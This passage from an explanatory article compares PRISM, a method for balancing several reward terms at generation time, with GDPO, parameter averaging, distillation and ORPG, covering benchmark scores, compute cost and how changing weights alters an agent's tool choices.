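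They also found a simpler remedy, which was to train a single policy with GDPO and put 90% of the weight on format. This policy reached 97.5% on the 1.5B model and was slightly more accurate on the same test than GDPO with equal weights. PRISM's largest lead might therefore be much smaller against a baseline with better weights. More training might also help the baselines, since in a tool-calling experiment with three rewards, PRISM came close to its best results after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000.

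The remaining results are closer. In tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM scored 53.5% on the benchmark's own accuracy measure and GDPO 52.1%. On strict accuracy, GDPO was ahead by 0.2 points. For helpfulness and safety, the same model answered prompts from three datasets, and reward models scored the answers:

| Prompts | Best baseline | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.26 | 3.41 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.53 | 3.65 |
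| PKU-SafeRLHF | 5.57 | 5.61 |

PRISM was ahead on both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three. But the paper doesn't give the untrained model's scores, so it's unclear how much any of the methods improved it.

### Changing the trade-off, and what it costs

Earlier, Byrnes wanted to change an agent's motives by reweighting its value estimates. PRISM's weights act directly on the choice of each token, so a change takes effect at the next one. Liang and colleagues tested this on a model trained for correct tool calls, correct format and long reasoning. They gave each term in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. The model scored highest on each term when that term had the largest weight.

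In one PRISM example, a user asks for two cinema tickets for a particular showing. The model calls the tool that buys tickets when most weight is on correctness, but calls a tool that looks up show times when most weight is on format or on length. So changing the weights can change what an agent does as well as its style, and designers would have to test each new setting.

A PRISM model with $N$ reward terms has to process every response $N+1$ times, and the computation and working memory grow accordingly. These passes run in parallel, so the delay is small. On eight GPUs, a response took 2.01 seconds with an ordinary 3B policy, 2.04 with PRISM using two terms, and 2.12 with three. These figures probably understate the slowdown on a busy server, where the extra computation would take capacity from other users' requests. The experiments use at most three terms, and someone still has to choose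 the weights by hand.

### Earlier and rival ways of combining models

Choosing the trade-off after training is an older idea. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) trains a single network that takes the reward weights as an input. Its example is a voice assistant that should be brief when giving driving directions but thorough about the weather.

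In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of one model on different rewards and averaged their parameters. This produces a single model that needs no extra computation per token, but averaging can fail when the copies' parameters differ too much. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics model with a coding model, both trained on worked examples instead of rewards. As the coding model's share grew, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%. Adding some examples from the other subject to each model's training data largely prevented this.

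PRISM's closest predecessor, by Shi and colleagues, also adds up weighted logits but takes them from separately trained models. With three equally weighted objectives, that method earned 12.8% more reward than averaging parameters, but training directly on the weighted sum of rewards balanced harmlessness and humour better. PRISM adds the shared network, the negative policy and training on the mixture's own rollouts. Liang and colleagues don't compare PRISM with either of these earlier methods, so nobody knows how much the additions help.

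Distillation avoids the extra computation per token because only one model runs. Wang, Bao and colleagues train one teacher for each reward, then train a single student with GDPO while also teaching it to match the average of the teachers' next-token predictions. However, the student's trade-off between the rewards is fixed. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model, although each specialises in a field such as coding or safety rather than in a single reward term.

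A student can match its teachers on their own tasks and still fail to combine their skills. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested students on tasks that needed two skills at once, such as coding with very long inputs. The students scored 18–24% below the best teacher.

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) challenges PRISM's argument most directly, because its method keeps a single policy. The method computes a separate gradient for each of two rewards, removes any part that conflicts, and stops the larger gradient from dominating when the two agree. It was tested on the same three datasets that PRISM used for helpfulness and safety, but with a different 4B model. Averaged over three runs, it scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO. Most of the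 gain came from balancing gradients that already agreed, so the bigger problem in that experiment was one reward dominating the other. Fixing it required neither separate policies nor extra computation when the model writes its answers.
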